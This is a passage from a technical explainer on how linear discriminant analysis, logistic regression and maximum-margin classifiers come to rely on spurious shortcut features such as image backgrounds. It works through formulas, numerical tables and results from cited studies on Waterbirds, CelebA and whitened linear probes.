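LDA is now much worse for the minority groups than the difference in means. The body score alone would have an error of 15.9% everywhere. At 90% agreement, the background alone is wrong in 10% of photographs, and combining it with the body score lowers the error only to 8.8%. Someone who looked at overall accuracy on photographs from the same collection would still prefer the combination.

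LDA misclassifies the average minority example when r > 1, or equivalently when ρσ_c² > σ_s² + 1 − ρ². This condition is stricter than the one for amplification because ρ is below 1. With the noisy body score in the second table, LDA amplifies the background once the agreement rate passes 55%, and misclassifies the average minority example once the rate passes about 81%. Between these rates, the shortcut gets more than its difference-in-means weight, but the body score can still outweigh it in a typical photograph.

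Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues use their lemma to show that minority examples lie closer to the boundary on average than majority examples, so a program that looks for uncertain examples has some chance of finding them. At 95% agreement and equal noise of 0.25, the average projected value is 0.49 for minority examples and 1.51 for majority examples. If LDA amplifies the shortcut, the minority examples can lie well inside the wrong class. In the second table, at 95% agreement, the average minority example is 3.5 units from the threshold on the wrong side, and the average majority example is 5.5 units from it on the correct side. The minority examples are still closer, but few of them look uncertain.

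At the other extreme, r is zero if the core feature has no noise and the shortcut still varies within classes. This is because a noiseless body score predicts the label perfectly in the regression on the labels, so the background adds nothing. If both features were noiseless and always agreed, the formula would be 0/0, because every positive combination of them separates the classes perfectly.

Since r is proportional to σ_c², halving the noise variance of the core feature halves the relative weight of the shortcut. Sharper pictures of the birds would therefore make LDA rely less on the background, even if nobody had identified the background as a problem. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a similar condition for the features a neural network learns under ordinary training. In its simplified model, the learned features are guaranteed to be useful after the shortcut's correlation breaks only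 if the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise. That model has the core features determine the label, instead of the reverse as here, so the agreement is only about the direction of the effect, not the exact threshold.

### A shortcut that never disagrees

When the agreement rate is 100%, the formula reduces to r = σ_c²/σ_s², which depends only on the noise, and LDA gives more weight to the less noisy feature. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) calls this ratio the spurious-core information ratio, which Sagawa's group introduced in 2020 to explain why very large models rely on shortcuts.

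*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) works through this case by fitting LDA only to examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Both features have a noise variance of 1, and the class means are ±μ_c for the core feature and ±μ_s for the shortcut, so the LDA weights are μ_c and μ_s. On the standard scale, the noise variances become 1/μ_c² and 1/μ_s², and r becomes μ_s²/μ_c², which matches the formula. If μ_s is larger than μ_c, the average example in which the shortcut disagrees with the label falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

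No rule for choosing weights can solve this problem from these data alone, because two different tasks can produce the same training distribution. In both, the background always matches the label in training, and the noise variance is 0.25 for the bird's body and 0.01 for the background. In the first task, the body is the core feature and the background is a shortcut. In the second, the label describes the background (someone wants to sort photographs by habitat), and the body is only correlated with it. A rule that discards the background in the first task must also discard it in the second, where only the background will still predict the label if that correlation breaks.

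Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of cows pictured on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal and one that looks at the ground can both be perfect on such pictures. Held-out pictures from the same source don't help tell them apart, because the classifiers agree on those as well. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert does. Their method trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled pictures from deployment, then collects labels for the pictures on which they disagree most. In their experiments where the shortcut was completely correlated with the label, four such labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128.

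The extra information can also come from a person who is shown which region of the image each classifier uses, as Lee and colleagues suggest. They cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A doctor knows from medicine, not from the X-rays, that the drain follows the diagnosis, and so would reject a classifier that relies on it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the more general point that separating features causally related to the label from those that merely correlate with it requires information beyond the training data.

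A few examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label reduce its weight, through the term 1 − ρ², but they don't identify it as a shortcut. A core feature can also disagree with the label, for instance when people mislabel examples, and LDA then reduces its weight in the same way.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two binary features. The first matches the label in 75% of examples and the second in 85%, and the two are independent given the label. Half the examples come from one environment and half from another, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from. The first feature could be the core one, matching the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the second could be the core feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the first matches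 it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both possibilities produce the same pooled data. The paper proves that such an alternative exists for any data distribution of this general kind.

In this example there is no noise around the levels, so the LDA weight of each feature is ρ/(1 − ρ²), which is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 for the first feature and 0.7/0.51 = 1.37 for the second. The second weight is larger, so the projection always has the sign of the second feature, and the first feature never changes a decision. This is fine under the second history, but under the first history it means that the core feature has no effect on decisions.

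Lin and colleagues built both histories from handwritten digits printed in two colours, with digit shape as the first feature and colour as the second. They tested each in an environment where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. If a network used colour alone, as LDA would, it would score 10% when shape is the core feature and 85% when colour is. Ordinary training came close, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. EIIL, a method for inferring the missing environments from a first model's behaviour, reached 67.2% when shape was the core feature but only 17.8% when colour was. Its success in the first case depended on an assumption that happened to fit. Invariant risk minimisation, which uses the true environment labels to search for features that support the same classifier in every environment, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

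### Representations with many features

A neural network seldom has one feature for the bird and another for the background. Both affect many of its internal features at once. Let u_c be the vector by which the label moves this representation and u_s the vector by which the background moves it. An example is then

x = y·u_c + a·u_s + noise,

where a is the level of the background, +1 or −1, and the noise has covariance matrix N. The difference between the class means is 2(u_c + ρu_s), so ρ is the shortcut's coefficient in the difference-in-means direction. Within a class, the background adds variance 1 − ρ² along u_s, and the covariance matrix becomes N + (1 − ρ²)u_s u_sᵀ.

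The added matrix involves only one direction, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its effect on the inverse. Write s² = u_sᵀN⁻¹u_s for the clarity of the shortcut, that is, the squared length of u_s measured in units of noise. If u_cᵀN⁻¹u_s = 0, the result is

w ∝ N⁻¹(u_c + k·u_s), with k = ρ / (1 + (1 − ρ²)s²).

LDA divides the shortcut's coefficient ρ by 1 + (1 − ρ²)s². Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) derive this expression in different notation in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*. They refit only the last, linear layer of a network using squared error, which gives the same direction as LDA. Their model has four normally distributed groups with a common covariance matrix. The two minority groups are the same size, and the background shifts both classes by the same vector.

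The larger s² is, the more LDA reduces k. This does not mean that clearer shortcuts have less influence, because N⁻¹ also gives more weight to clear directions. To compare influences, let t² = u_cᵀN⁻¹u_c be the clarity of the core feature. Changing the background moves the projected value by an amount proportional to ks², and changing the bird moves it by an amount proportional to t². The ratio ks²/t² is r when there are just two features, and it extends r to any number of them. With 95% agreement and t² = 4 it has these values:

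| Clarity of the shortcut, s² | Divisor 1 + (1 − ρ²)s² | k | r for LDA | r if the coefficient stayed at ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.045 | 1.13 | 22.5 |

However clear the shortcut is, r stays below ρ/((1 − ρ²)t²), which is 1.18 here. This limit depends on the clarity of the core feature and on the disagreeing examples, without which r would have no limit. The limit matters for large networks, where hundreds of internal features may respond to the background and together make s² very large.

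The condition u_cᵀN⁻¹u_s = 0 requires the two vectors to be perpendicular only after the noise has been whitened. In a numerical example by Welfert and colleagues, the label moves the representation along (−1, −1) and the background moves it along (0, 1), so the angle between the two directions is 135 degrees. The noise has variances of 0.002 and 0.003 and a covariance of 0.002, and whitening it makes the angle exactly 90 degrees.

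They also give the minority error in closed form. In the notation used here it is

Φ(−(t² − ks²)/√(t² + k²s²)).

In their example, the agreement rate is about 97%, t² is 7.8 and s² is 15.6. LDA divides ρ = 0.94 by 2.9, so k = 0.32, and the minority error is 18.6%. That error would be 0.3% if both backgrounds were equally common in each class. Welfert and colleagues prove that, under the perpendicularity condition, the minority groups always have the highest error, and this error falls steadily as their share of the data grows.

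Correlated noise complicates this. If u_cᵀN⁻¹u_s is some number m other than zero, the coefficient becomes

k = (ρ − (1 − ρ²)m) / (1 + (1 − ρ²)s²),

and N⁻¹u_c by itself already puts some weight on the shortcut. The net effect is easier to see with two features whose noises have covariance q. LDA then gives

r = (ρσ_c² − q) / (σ_s² + 1 − ρ² − ρq).

With 95% agreement and both noise variances at 0.25, r is 0.51 when the noises are independent. It falls to 0.31 when their correlation is 0.5 and rises to 0.63 when it is −0.5. A positive correlation makes it useful to subtract the background from the body score, as with brightness in the previous section. This offsets the positive weight the background receives as evidence for the label. At a correlation of 0.9, the two effects cancel and the background gets no weight. Above 0.9, its weight is negative, so photographs are easier to classify when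 the background disagrees with the label.

A zero weight of this kind depends on q happening to match ρσ_c², so different lighting or a different camera could make the weight nonzero. It is therefore not evidence that LDA can distinguish the shortcut from other features.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses LDA with correlated noise as a baseline for other models. It defines a model's shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus LDA's. In the paper's synthetic data, the shortcut is normally distributed and LDA is the best possible classifier. The core feature has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples, and the noises have a correlation of 0.6. For a shortcut whose sign matches the label in 85% of examples, the LDA weight on the shortcut works out to 0.41 times the core weight, compared with 0.81 times if the noises were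 independent.

By this definition, a model can rely on a shortcut without being biased, because using the shortcut is the best way to classify data from the training distribution. The definition suits Hermann and colleagues' question, which is whether a network relies on a shortcut *more* than the statistics justify. It doesn't measure the damage that even LDA's level of reliance causes when the correlation no longer holds.

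### More than two classes

With K classes, LDA can keep up to K − 1 directions, and a shortcut may affect only some of them. For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 95% of the 0s and 1s coloured red and 95% of the 2s and 3s coloured green. Colour is then a shortcut for telling 0s and 1s from 2s and 3s, but only a nuisance for telling 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, because its average is the same for both digits in each pair.

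Suppose there are three core features with independent noise:

- A noisy feature with mean +1 for the digits 0 and 1, mean −1 for 2 and 3, and variance 1.
- A feature with mean +1 for 0, −1 for 1 and zero for the other two digits, and variance 0.125.
- A feature with mean +1 for 2, −1 for 3 and zero for the other two digits, and variance 0.25.

Colour is coded as +1 for red and −1 for green, with a noise variance of 0.01. Fisher's criterion, defined here as the variance between class means divided by the variance within classes, ranks the directions as follows.

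| What the direction separates | Criterion, core features only | Criterion, with colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 from 2 and 3 | 1 | 5.05 |
| 0 from 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 from 3 | 2 | 2 |

Colour adds ρ²/(σ_s² + 1 − ρ²) = 0.81/0.2 = 4.05 to the first row. In that row's direction, colour has 4.5 times the weight of the noisy core feature, the same ratio r as in the two-class table. It has zero weight in the other two directions.

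People often keep only two directions, for example to draw a scatter plot. From the core features alone, LDA would keep the features that separate 0 from 1 and 2 from 3. The four class means would lie at the tips of a cross, and assigning each digit to the nearest mean, with distance measured in units of noise, would classify more than 90% of the digits correctly, whatever their colours. With colour included, LDA keeps the colour direction and the one that separates 0 from 1. The digits 2 and 3 then have the same distribution in the plot, so a classifier can only guess between them. Its accuracy can't exceed 75% even on the training data, and falls further when the colours change.

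In problems with several classes, a shortcut can do harm without directly overriding any core feature, because it takes up one of the projection's limited number of dimensions. The digits 2 and 3 then become harder to tell apart, even though the difference between them has nothing to do with colour.

Keeping all three directions avoids this loss. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) proves that when classes are normally distributed with a common covariance matrix, the K − 1 directions of LDA preserve the divergence between every pair of classes. Divergence measures how distinguishable two classes are. But colour still has 4.5 times the weight of the core feature in its own direction, so the digits 0 and 1 remain easy to confuse with 2 and 3 when the colours change.

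LDA can lose a class distinction even without a shortcut, and this is an old problem. *A Convex formulation for linear discriminant analysis* (2025) calls it class collapse and gives a toy example in which LDA mixes two of five classes. Class collapse arises because Fisher's criterion sums squared distances over all pairs of classes. In the digit example, colour separates four of the six pairs, while only one pair depends entirely on the feature that separates 2 from 3.

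A single unusual class can have the same effect. *Self-Weighted Robust LDA for Multiclass Classification with Edge Classes* (2020) gives the example of the black-footed albatross, which lies so far from four other kinds of bird that separating it dominates the criterion, and the other four overlap. One remedy the paper describes is to maximise the smallest distance between any two classes instead of the sum of these distances. This would not leave the digits 2 and 3 overlapping. But it also uses only the distances between labelled classes, so a distance due to colour counts as much as one due to shape.

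## Discriminant analysis compared with logistic regression and maximum-margin classifiers

People would now be much more likely to use logistic regression than LDA on the waterbird photographs, either as the last layer of a neural network or as a *linear probe*, a linear classifier fitted on a trained network's frozen internal representation. Like LDA, logistic regression compares a projection wᵀx with a threshold, but it chooses w differently, so it can give a shortcut much less or much more weight than LDA does on the same data.

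Logistic regression and LDA both penalise each training example according to its *margin* m, which is its label (+1 or −1) times its projected value, measured from the threshold. The margin is positive when the example is classified correctly. Logistic regression minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−m)) over the training examples, a loss that keeps falling as m grows. LDA, when written as a regression on the labels, minimises the sum of (1 − m)². An example with a margin of 3 therefore adds as much to LDA's loss as one with a margin of −1, although only the second is misclassified.

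### When the classes overlap

If no line or plane separates the training classes, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite weights. If there is also no penalty on large weights, changing the units of the features does not change the predictions, which is also true of LDA.

Suppose that the body score is normally distributed within each class and the background has no measurement noise. A body score of x multiplies the odds of a waterbird by exp(2x/σ_c²), and a water background multiplies them by p/(1 − p). The logarithm of the odds is linear in both features, so with unlimited data logistic regression finds it exactly, and

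r = ½σ_c² ln(p/(1 − p)).

For the same data, the LDA formula gives ρσ_c²/(1 − ρ²), which is always larger. The table compares the two for σ_c = 0.6, where the body score alone would misclassify 4.8% of every group.

| Agreement rate | r, LDA | r, logistic regression | Minority error, LDA | Minority error, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 37% | 16% |
| 95% | 1.71 | 0.53 | 88% | 22% |
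| 99% | 8.91 | 0.83 | almost 100% | 39% |

LDA uses only means and variances, so it gives the background too much weight. When the background agrees with the label 99% of the time, its class means are ±0.98 and its within-class standard deviation is 0.2. A waterbird on land therefore lies ten standard deviations from the waterbird mean and almost exactly at the landbird mean. LDA treats this as overwhelming evidence for a landbird, as it would be if the background were normally distributed. Logistic regression gives the background less weight because it favors a landbird by only 99 to 1.

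### From logistic regression to the maximum margin

The result changes when a line or plane separates the training classes, which is almost always possible when there are more features than examples. Doubling w then doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. During training, the length of w grows without limit while its direction converges.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the separating line or plane whose distance to the nearest training example is greatest. This happens because each example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to exp(−m) for large m. By this approximation, an example with a margin of 1 pulls about 2.7 times as hard as one with a margin of 2. Once w is ten times as long, their margins are 10 and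 20, and the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Later training steps therefore depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, and they turn w toward the direction that puts the boundary as far from those examples as possible.

The weight vector w turns towards the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that this turning progresses only logarithmically compared with the fall in the loss, so the direction of w can keep changing long after the training error reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this late phase as one in which w grows longer while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin direction.

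The distance from an example to the boundary is the margin m divided by the length of w. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore given by the shortest w for which every training example has a margin of at least 1. Unlike LDA, it depends on the units of the features. If the background is recorded as ±10 instead of ±1, a weight one tenth the size has the same effect, which makes w shorter.

### Fitting the minority examples with noise

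If the only features were a body score and a background, the maximum-margin classifier could not rely heavily on the background. It has to classify every minority training example correctly, so r, the background's weight relative to the body score's, must be below the lowest body score among those examples (scores are positive when they favor the correct class). When the data also contain many noise features, the classifier can rely more on the background, because it can use a minority example's own noise to classify that example correctly.

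The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the noise features far outnumber the examples. The noise vectors of different examples are then nearly perpendicular. Write D for the squared length of one such vector. By adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w, the classifier can raise that example's margin by e without changing the others, and this adds e²/D to the squared length of w. If the background takes the values ±B, and w_c and w_s are the weights on the body score and background on the standard scale, the classifier minimises

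w_c² + w_s²/B² + (1/D) Σ_i e_i²,

where e_i is how far the body score and background leave example i short of a margin of 1. As long as no example already exceeds 1, this is a least-squares regression on the labels with a penalty on large weights. Its solution is

r = ρ(σ_c² + t) / (σ_s² + t/B² + 1 − ρ²), with t = D/n.

This is the LDA formula with extra noise variance of t on the core feature and t/B² on the shortcut, so a large-scale shortcut receives little extra noise. The ratio r has its LDA value when t is close to zero and approaches ρB², the value for the difference-in-means direction in the recorded units, when t is very large. The maximum-margin classifier therefore lies between LDA and difference-in-means, and moves towards difference-in-means as the noise vectors get longer or the number of examples falls.

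In the following table, neither the body score nor the background has any noise, the agreement rate is 90%, and t = 1. LDA would have r = 0 in every row.

| Background values | r | Minority margin from body score and background | Minority margin from noise features | Majority margin from noise features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| ±3 | 1.70 | −0.21 | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| ±10 | 2.16 | −0.31 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

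Every training example has a margin of exactly 1. On a new photograph, the noise features contribute nothing on average, so the third column gives the average score of a new waterbird on land. In the last two rows, such a bird is usually misclassified. LDA would also give the value of 2.16 if the body score had a noise variance of 1 and the background score had a noise variance of 0.01, so the classifier weights a perfect body score as if it were very noisy.

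The maximum-margin classifier uses noise mainly to fit the minority examples because there are so few of them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) calls this *geometric skew*. It is measured by dividing the length w needs to fit the minority examples without the shortcut by the length it needs to fit all examples without the shortcut. If this ratio is close to zero, the classifier must give the shortcut substantial weight, and if it is close to one, that weight must be small. For the data in the table, where 100 of the 1,000 examples are minority examples, the two lengths are 0.30 and 0.71, and the ratio is 0.43.

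In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a core feature that perfectly determines the label, because in many image-recognition tasks, such as identifying hair colour, the image does determine the label. Their experiment used 1,000 training examples with 300 features: a noiseless core feature with values ±1, a shortcut with values ±10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. Logistic regression classified all training examples correctly. On new data, it correctly classified about 90% of majority examples but only about 30% of minority examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

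They also proved that the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature when the minority is small enough and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The theorem also requires at least C₁k log(3n) features, where k is the number of minority examples and C₁ is an unspecified constant. In the experiment, k log(3n) is about 800, so 300 features are enough only if C₁ is below about 0.4, and the theorem may not apply. Slow convergence could also explain the experiment's result, since gradient descent learns large-scale features faster.

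Another theorem by Puli and colleagues shows why LDA avoids the problem on such data. If there are fewer features than examples, the only way to give every example the same positive margin is to use the core feature alone. LDA's regression finds this solution because its loss, (1 − m)², is zero when every margin m is 1. Minimizing the logistic loss need not equalize the margins, because the loss keeps falling when the majority examples get larger margins than the minority. Puli and colleagues designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a set value, and these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and text tasks.

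### Larger models and penalised regression

The same mechanism helps explain why larger models can be less robust. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while weighting the training examples so that all four groups counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit the training set perfectly. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

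Weighting the training examples didn't protect the large models because the maximum-margin rule doesn't depend on the weights. It requires every example to have a margin of at least 1, however much that example counts in the loss. A small model cannot satisfy all these constraints, so the weights still influence which errors it makes.

To find the cause of the effect, Sagawa and colleagues generated data with 100 core features and 100 shortcut features. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest ones. When they removed the information from the shortcut features, or made the majority and minority groups equally large, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. In their default setting, each core feature had 100 times the noise variance of each shortcut feature. By the formula for r, even unweighted LDA would amplify the shortcut on these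 data (r = 2.2). The shortcut therefore helped predict the training labels, whereas in Puli's experiment it added nothing.

Later theory reaches similar conclusions for regression. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) models the label as a linear function of the core features plus noise. It measures reliance on the shortcut by combining one example's shortcut with the core features of an unrelated example, such as a truck on a boat's blue background, and computing the covariance between the prediction and the original example's label. With enough training examples, this covariance is zero on average for ordinary least squares. The nonzero r of LDA is consistent with this result, because the body score in the waterbird model is a noisy measurement of the label, so the background adds information.

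A penalty on large weights makes the covariance positive, and the upper bound on the covariance rises with the shortcut's variance along its main direction. When Bombari and Mondelli partly whitened the backgrounds in pictures of boats and trucks before fitting a penalised regression, the model relied less on the backgrounds. They also proved that a model with many more random non-linear features than examples gives nearly the same predictions as a penalised linear regression, even without an added penalty. The noise features in the margin calculation above have the same effect.

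### An experiment with both classifiers

Li and colleagues fitted LDA and unpenalised logistic regression to the same synthetic data. Each example had a core feature with mean ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a noiseless shortcut with 90% agreement, and 1,024 noise features with a variance of 0.36. They repeated the experiment 25 times for each training set size and measured accuracy separately for the majority and minority groups.

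LDA and logistic regression had similar accuracy on data like the training set, but LDA was far more accurate on the minority group and had almost no accuracy gap between groups. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands. Logistic regression also gave more weight to the noise features than LDA did.

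If the shortcut takes the values ±1, the formulas explain much of this. For LDA with unlimited data, r = 0.8 × 0.0225/0.36 = 0.05. For the maximum-margin classifier with 100 examples, D is about 369, so t is 3.7 and r is about 0.73. The difference comes from the noise features, which let logistic regression fit each minority example individually.

The result with 16 examples needs a different explanation. In about one in five samples of that size, the shortcut matches the label in every example. It then has no variation within classes, so the population formula would give it all the weight. But with 16 examples and 1,026 features, the within-class scatter matrix isn't invertible, so the weights depend on what replaces the inverse. A common replacement, the pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to any feature that doesn't vary within classes, including a shortcut that always matches the label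 and any equally constant core feature. The near-zero weight at 16 examples is therefore weak evidence that LDA can detect an unreliable feature from so little data.

When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the core feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both on data like the training set and on the minority. The LDA formula gives r = 0.8, up from 0.05. With unlimited data, logistic regression would have r = 0.40, as in the first table of this section. Its error would be 2.5% overall and 16% on the minority, compared with 3.8% and 37% for LDA. With few examples, the margin formula also gives r = 0.8 at every value of t, so LDA has no advantage there either.

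### When each method does better

To map these differences, Li and colleagues varied the scale B of the shortcut and the variance of the noise features, with 32 training examples and about 1,000 features. They coloured each combination by which method did better on data like the training set and which did better when the correlation changed. They call the result a *generalisation phase diagram*, after the diagrams that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure.

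| Region | Better on data like the training set | Better when the correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise features | LDA | LDA |
| Weak noise features | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise, fairly large shortcut scale | Logistic regression | LDA |
| Very rare combinations | LDA | Logistic regression |

Weak noise features have short noise vectors, so fitting an example with them takes large weights. Logistic regression must then use features that many examples share. LDA benefits less from weak noise because it rescales features by their spread. When the noise features are strong, logistic regression can fit all 32 examples mostly with noise, and little of what it learns applies to new data. At intermediate noise strengths, it relies on the shortcut enough to do well on similar data but badly when the correlation between the shortcut and the label changes.

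As the core feature gets noisier, LDA gives more weight to the shortcut and noise features. Li and colleagues point out that neither method is always better, even in this simple setting.

They also place five real benchmarks in these regions. Waterbirds and FMoW, a collection of satellite images, go in the first region, and CelebA and CivilComments go in the third. Camelyon, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, lies on the border between the two. They based these placements on which classifier did better, not on measured shortcut scale or noise, so the placements don't test whether the diagram could have predicted the results.

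The classifiers in that comparison were large generative models, not LDA. They classify an example by choosing the label under which it is most probable. With every model trained from scratch, they had better worst-group accuracy or accuracy on shifted test data than ordinary networks on all five benchmarks, for example 79.4% against 32.2% on Waterbirds. They have no single projection, so the formulas for r don't apply to them, and their success isn't direct evidence about LDA.

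### Whether LDA favours consistent features

Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers, including LDA, favour what they call "consistently predictive" features, meaning those that agree with the true label as often as possible. In their example, this favours the core feature. But a shortcut can also be consistent, so testing their interpretation requires a shortcut that predicts the label almost perfectly and a core feature that predicts it even better.

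With the core feature's standard deviation still at 0.15, classifying by its sign would give fewer than one error in ten billion examples. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 99.5% of examples, LDA nevertheless gives it more weight than the core feature, with r = 1.12, and misclassifies about 79% of minority examples. Even on the training distribution, this classifier makes more errors than the core feature alone. With unlimited data, logistic regression would have r = 0.06.

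The formula for r depends on within-class variance, not on how often a feature's sign is right. Here that variance is 0.0225 for the core feature and 0.0199 for the shortcut, even though all of the shortcut's variance comes from errors. Li and colleagues also describe the tendency as one towards low-variance features, which fits the formula better. On these data, the core feature's low variance protects LDA from the shortcut only up to an agreement rate of 99.4%. Above that rate, LDA misclassifies the average minority example.

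*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) gives a related condition in a theorem about a two-layer network early in training, with squared error as the loss and a very small share of minority examples. If the shortcut has much less noise relative to its size than the core feature does, the network's output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the shortcut. This can happen even when the core feature predicts the label more reliably.

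### Whitening before fitting the maximum margin

LDA and the maximum-margin classifier treat scale differently, so one can combine them by whitening the data first. Holstege and colleagues propose this for linear probes. The method doesn't require group labels or knowledge of what the shortcut might be.

They begin by rewriting the maximum-margin problem in whitened coordinates. If the data have variance λ_k along their k-th principal direction, and v_k is the classifier's weight on that direction after whitening, the squared length of w is

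Σ_k v_k²/λ_k.

A direction with variance 100 therefore adds only a hundredth as much to the squared length of the weight vector as a direction with variance 1 and the same whitened weight. The maximum-margin classifier minimises this length, so it favours high-variance directions. Fitting the classifier to whitened data removes the division by the variance λ_k, so the directions it uses depend only on the margins in the whitened data. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also favours high-variance directions, and whitening removes that preference too.

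The squared length of the whitened weights is also proportional to the average squared margin. The classifier therefore minimizes this average while keeping every margin at least 1, which pushes all margins towards the same value. This links whitening to Puli and colleagues' work on equal margins.

The previous section used the result that, when whitened data have more features than examples, every margin is exactly 1 and the classifier is a least-squares fit to the labels. The proof assumes that the data are centred and both labels are equally common. Each constraint requires a margin of at least 1, so the average margin must also be at least 1. This average is the inner product of v with the vector a = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z_i, where z_i is a whitened example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, v can't be shorter than 1/|a|, which is exactly the length of the vector a/|a|². With more features than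 examples, all whitened examples have the same length and are equally far apart, so a/|a|² gives each of them a margin of exactly 1 and is therefore the shortest vector that satisfies every constraint.

Their main theorem, which gave the limiting weight ratio in the previous section, also gives the weights themselves. When both features have a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and agreement is 90%, the weights on the standard scale are 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the shortcut, regardless of the shortcut's units. Their simulation used 1,000 training examples, a shortcut at five times its standard scale, and noise vectors with an average squared length of 400. The margin formula gives r ≈ 0.85 for the unwhitened classifier on such data if the noise features far outnumber the examples.

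Whitening can also make the projected values of new examples noisier. If the number of noise features is ψ times the number of examples, the theorem implies that they add variance 0.0097/(ψ − 1) to the projected value of a new example. With twice as many noise features as examples, this is negligible. With 1% more, the standard deviation of the added noise is about 1, as large as the average margin, because whitening has inflated directions in which the training data hardly vary. Holstege and colleagues therefore usually whiten with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance, which moderates these extreme variances.

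### Results with linear probes

To test the method, they fine-tuned the image network ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then fitted a penalised logistic regression on each network's final representation in three ways: without preprocessing, after standardising each coordinate to unit variance, and after whitening. They chose the penalty strength by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, without using group labels.

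| Benchmark | Change in worst-group accuracy from whitening |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13.5 points above no preprocessing, 23.6 above standardisation |
| CelebA | Significant gain over both |
| MultiNLI | No significant change |

The image results are averages over ten repetitions, and the MultiNLI results over five. Average accuracy, with each group weighted equally, also rose on both image benchmarks, so the gains did not come only at the expense of other groups. Results were similar with a different image network, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

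Standardising does less than whitening because it does not remove correlations between coordinates. If 100 coordinates have unit variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, their common direction has a variance of about 31. Many coordinates that respond to the background can therefore still form a high-variance shortcut.

To test their explanation, Holstege and colleagues measured how closely each classifier aligned with high-variance directions. The unprocessed probe aligned with the highest-variance directions, and the whitened probe with directions of much lower variance. Standardisation also reduced the alignment, but by less. Yet on Waterbirds, the standardised probe did about 10 points worse on the worst group than the unprocessed one. Alignment with high-variance directions therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the directions the classifier uses instead also matter.

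They also added whitening to three existing correction methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) fits a new probe on data with equal numbers from each group. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to examples on which the original network did badly, and NeuronTune removes coordinates that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, DFR and AFR had higher worst-group accuracy with whitening than with either alternative, and NeuronTune had higher worst-group accuracy with whitening than with standardisation. Most other differences were not significant, but whitening lowered NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. In several of these cases, the correction method had already moved the probe away from high-variance directions, so whitening had less to correct.

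### When the shortcut does not have high variance

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes shortcuts lie along high-variance directions. The margin formula allows a more exact condition for the two-feature model. Whitening moves r from its maximum-margin value to its LDA value, and comparing the two shows that this lowers r only if

B²(σ_s² + 1 − ρ²) > σ_c².

The left side is the within-class variance of the shortcut in its recorded units, and the right side is that of the core feature. A shortcut that almost always agrees with the label can have a small within-class variance even if its total variance is large.

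Suppose the core feature has a noise variance of 0.25, and the shortcut is noiseless, with values of ±0.5 that match the label 90% of the time. The shortcut's within-class variance is then 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, so the condition fails. With t = 1, the maximum-margin classifier has r = 0.8 × 1.25/4.36 = 0.23, and whitening raises r to 0.8 × 0.25/0.36 = 0.56. This happens because the shortcut's small scale had kept its weight low, and whitening removes the effect of scale.

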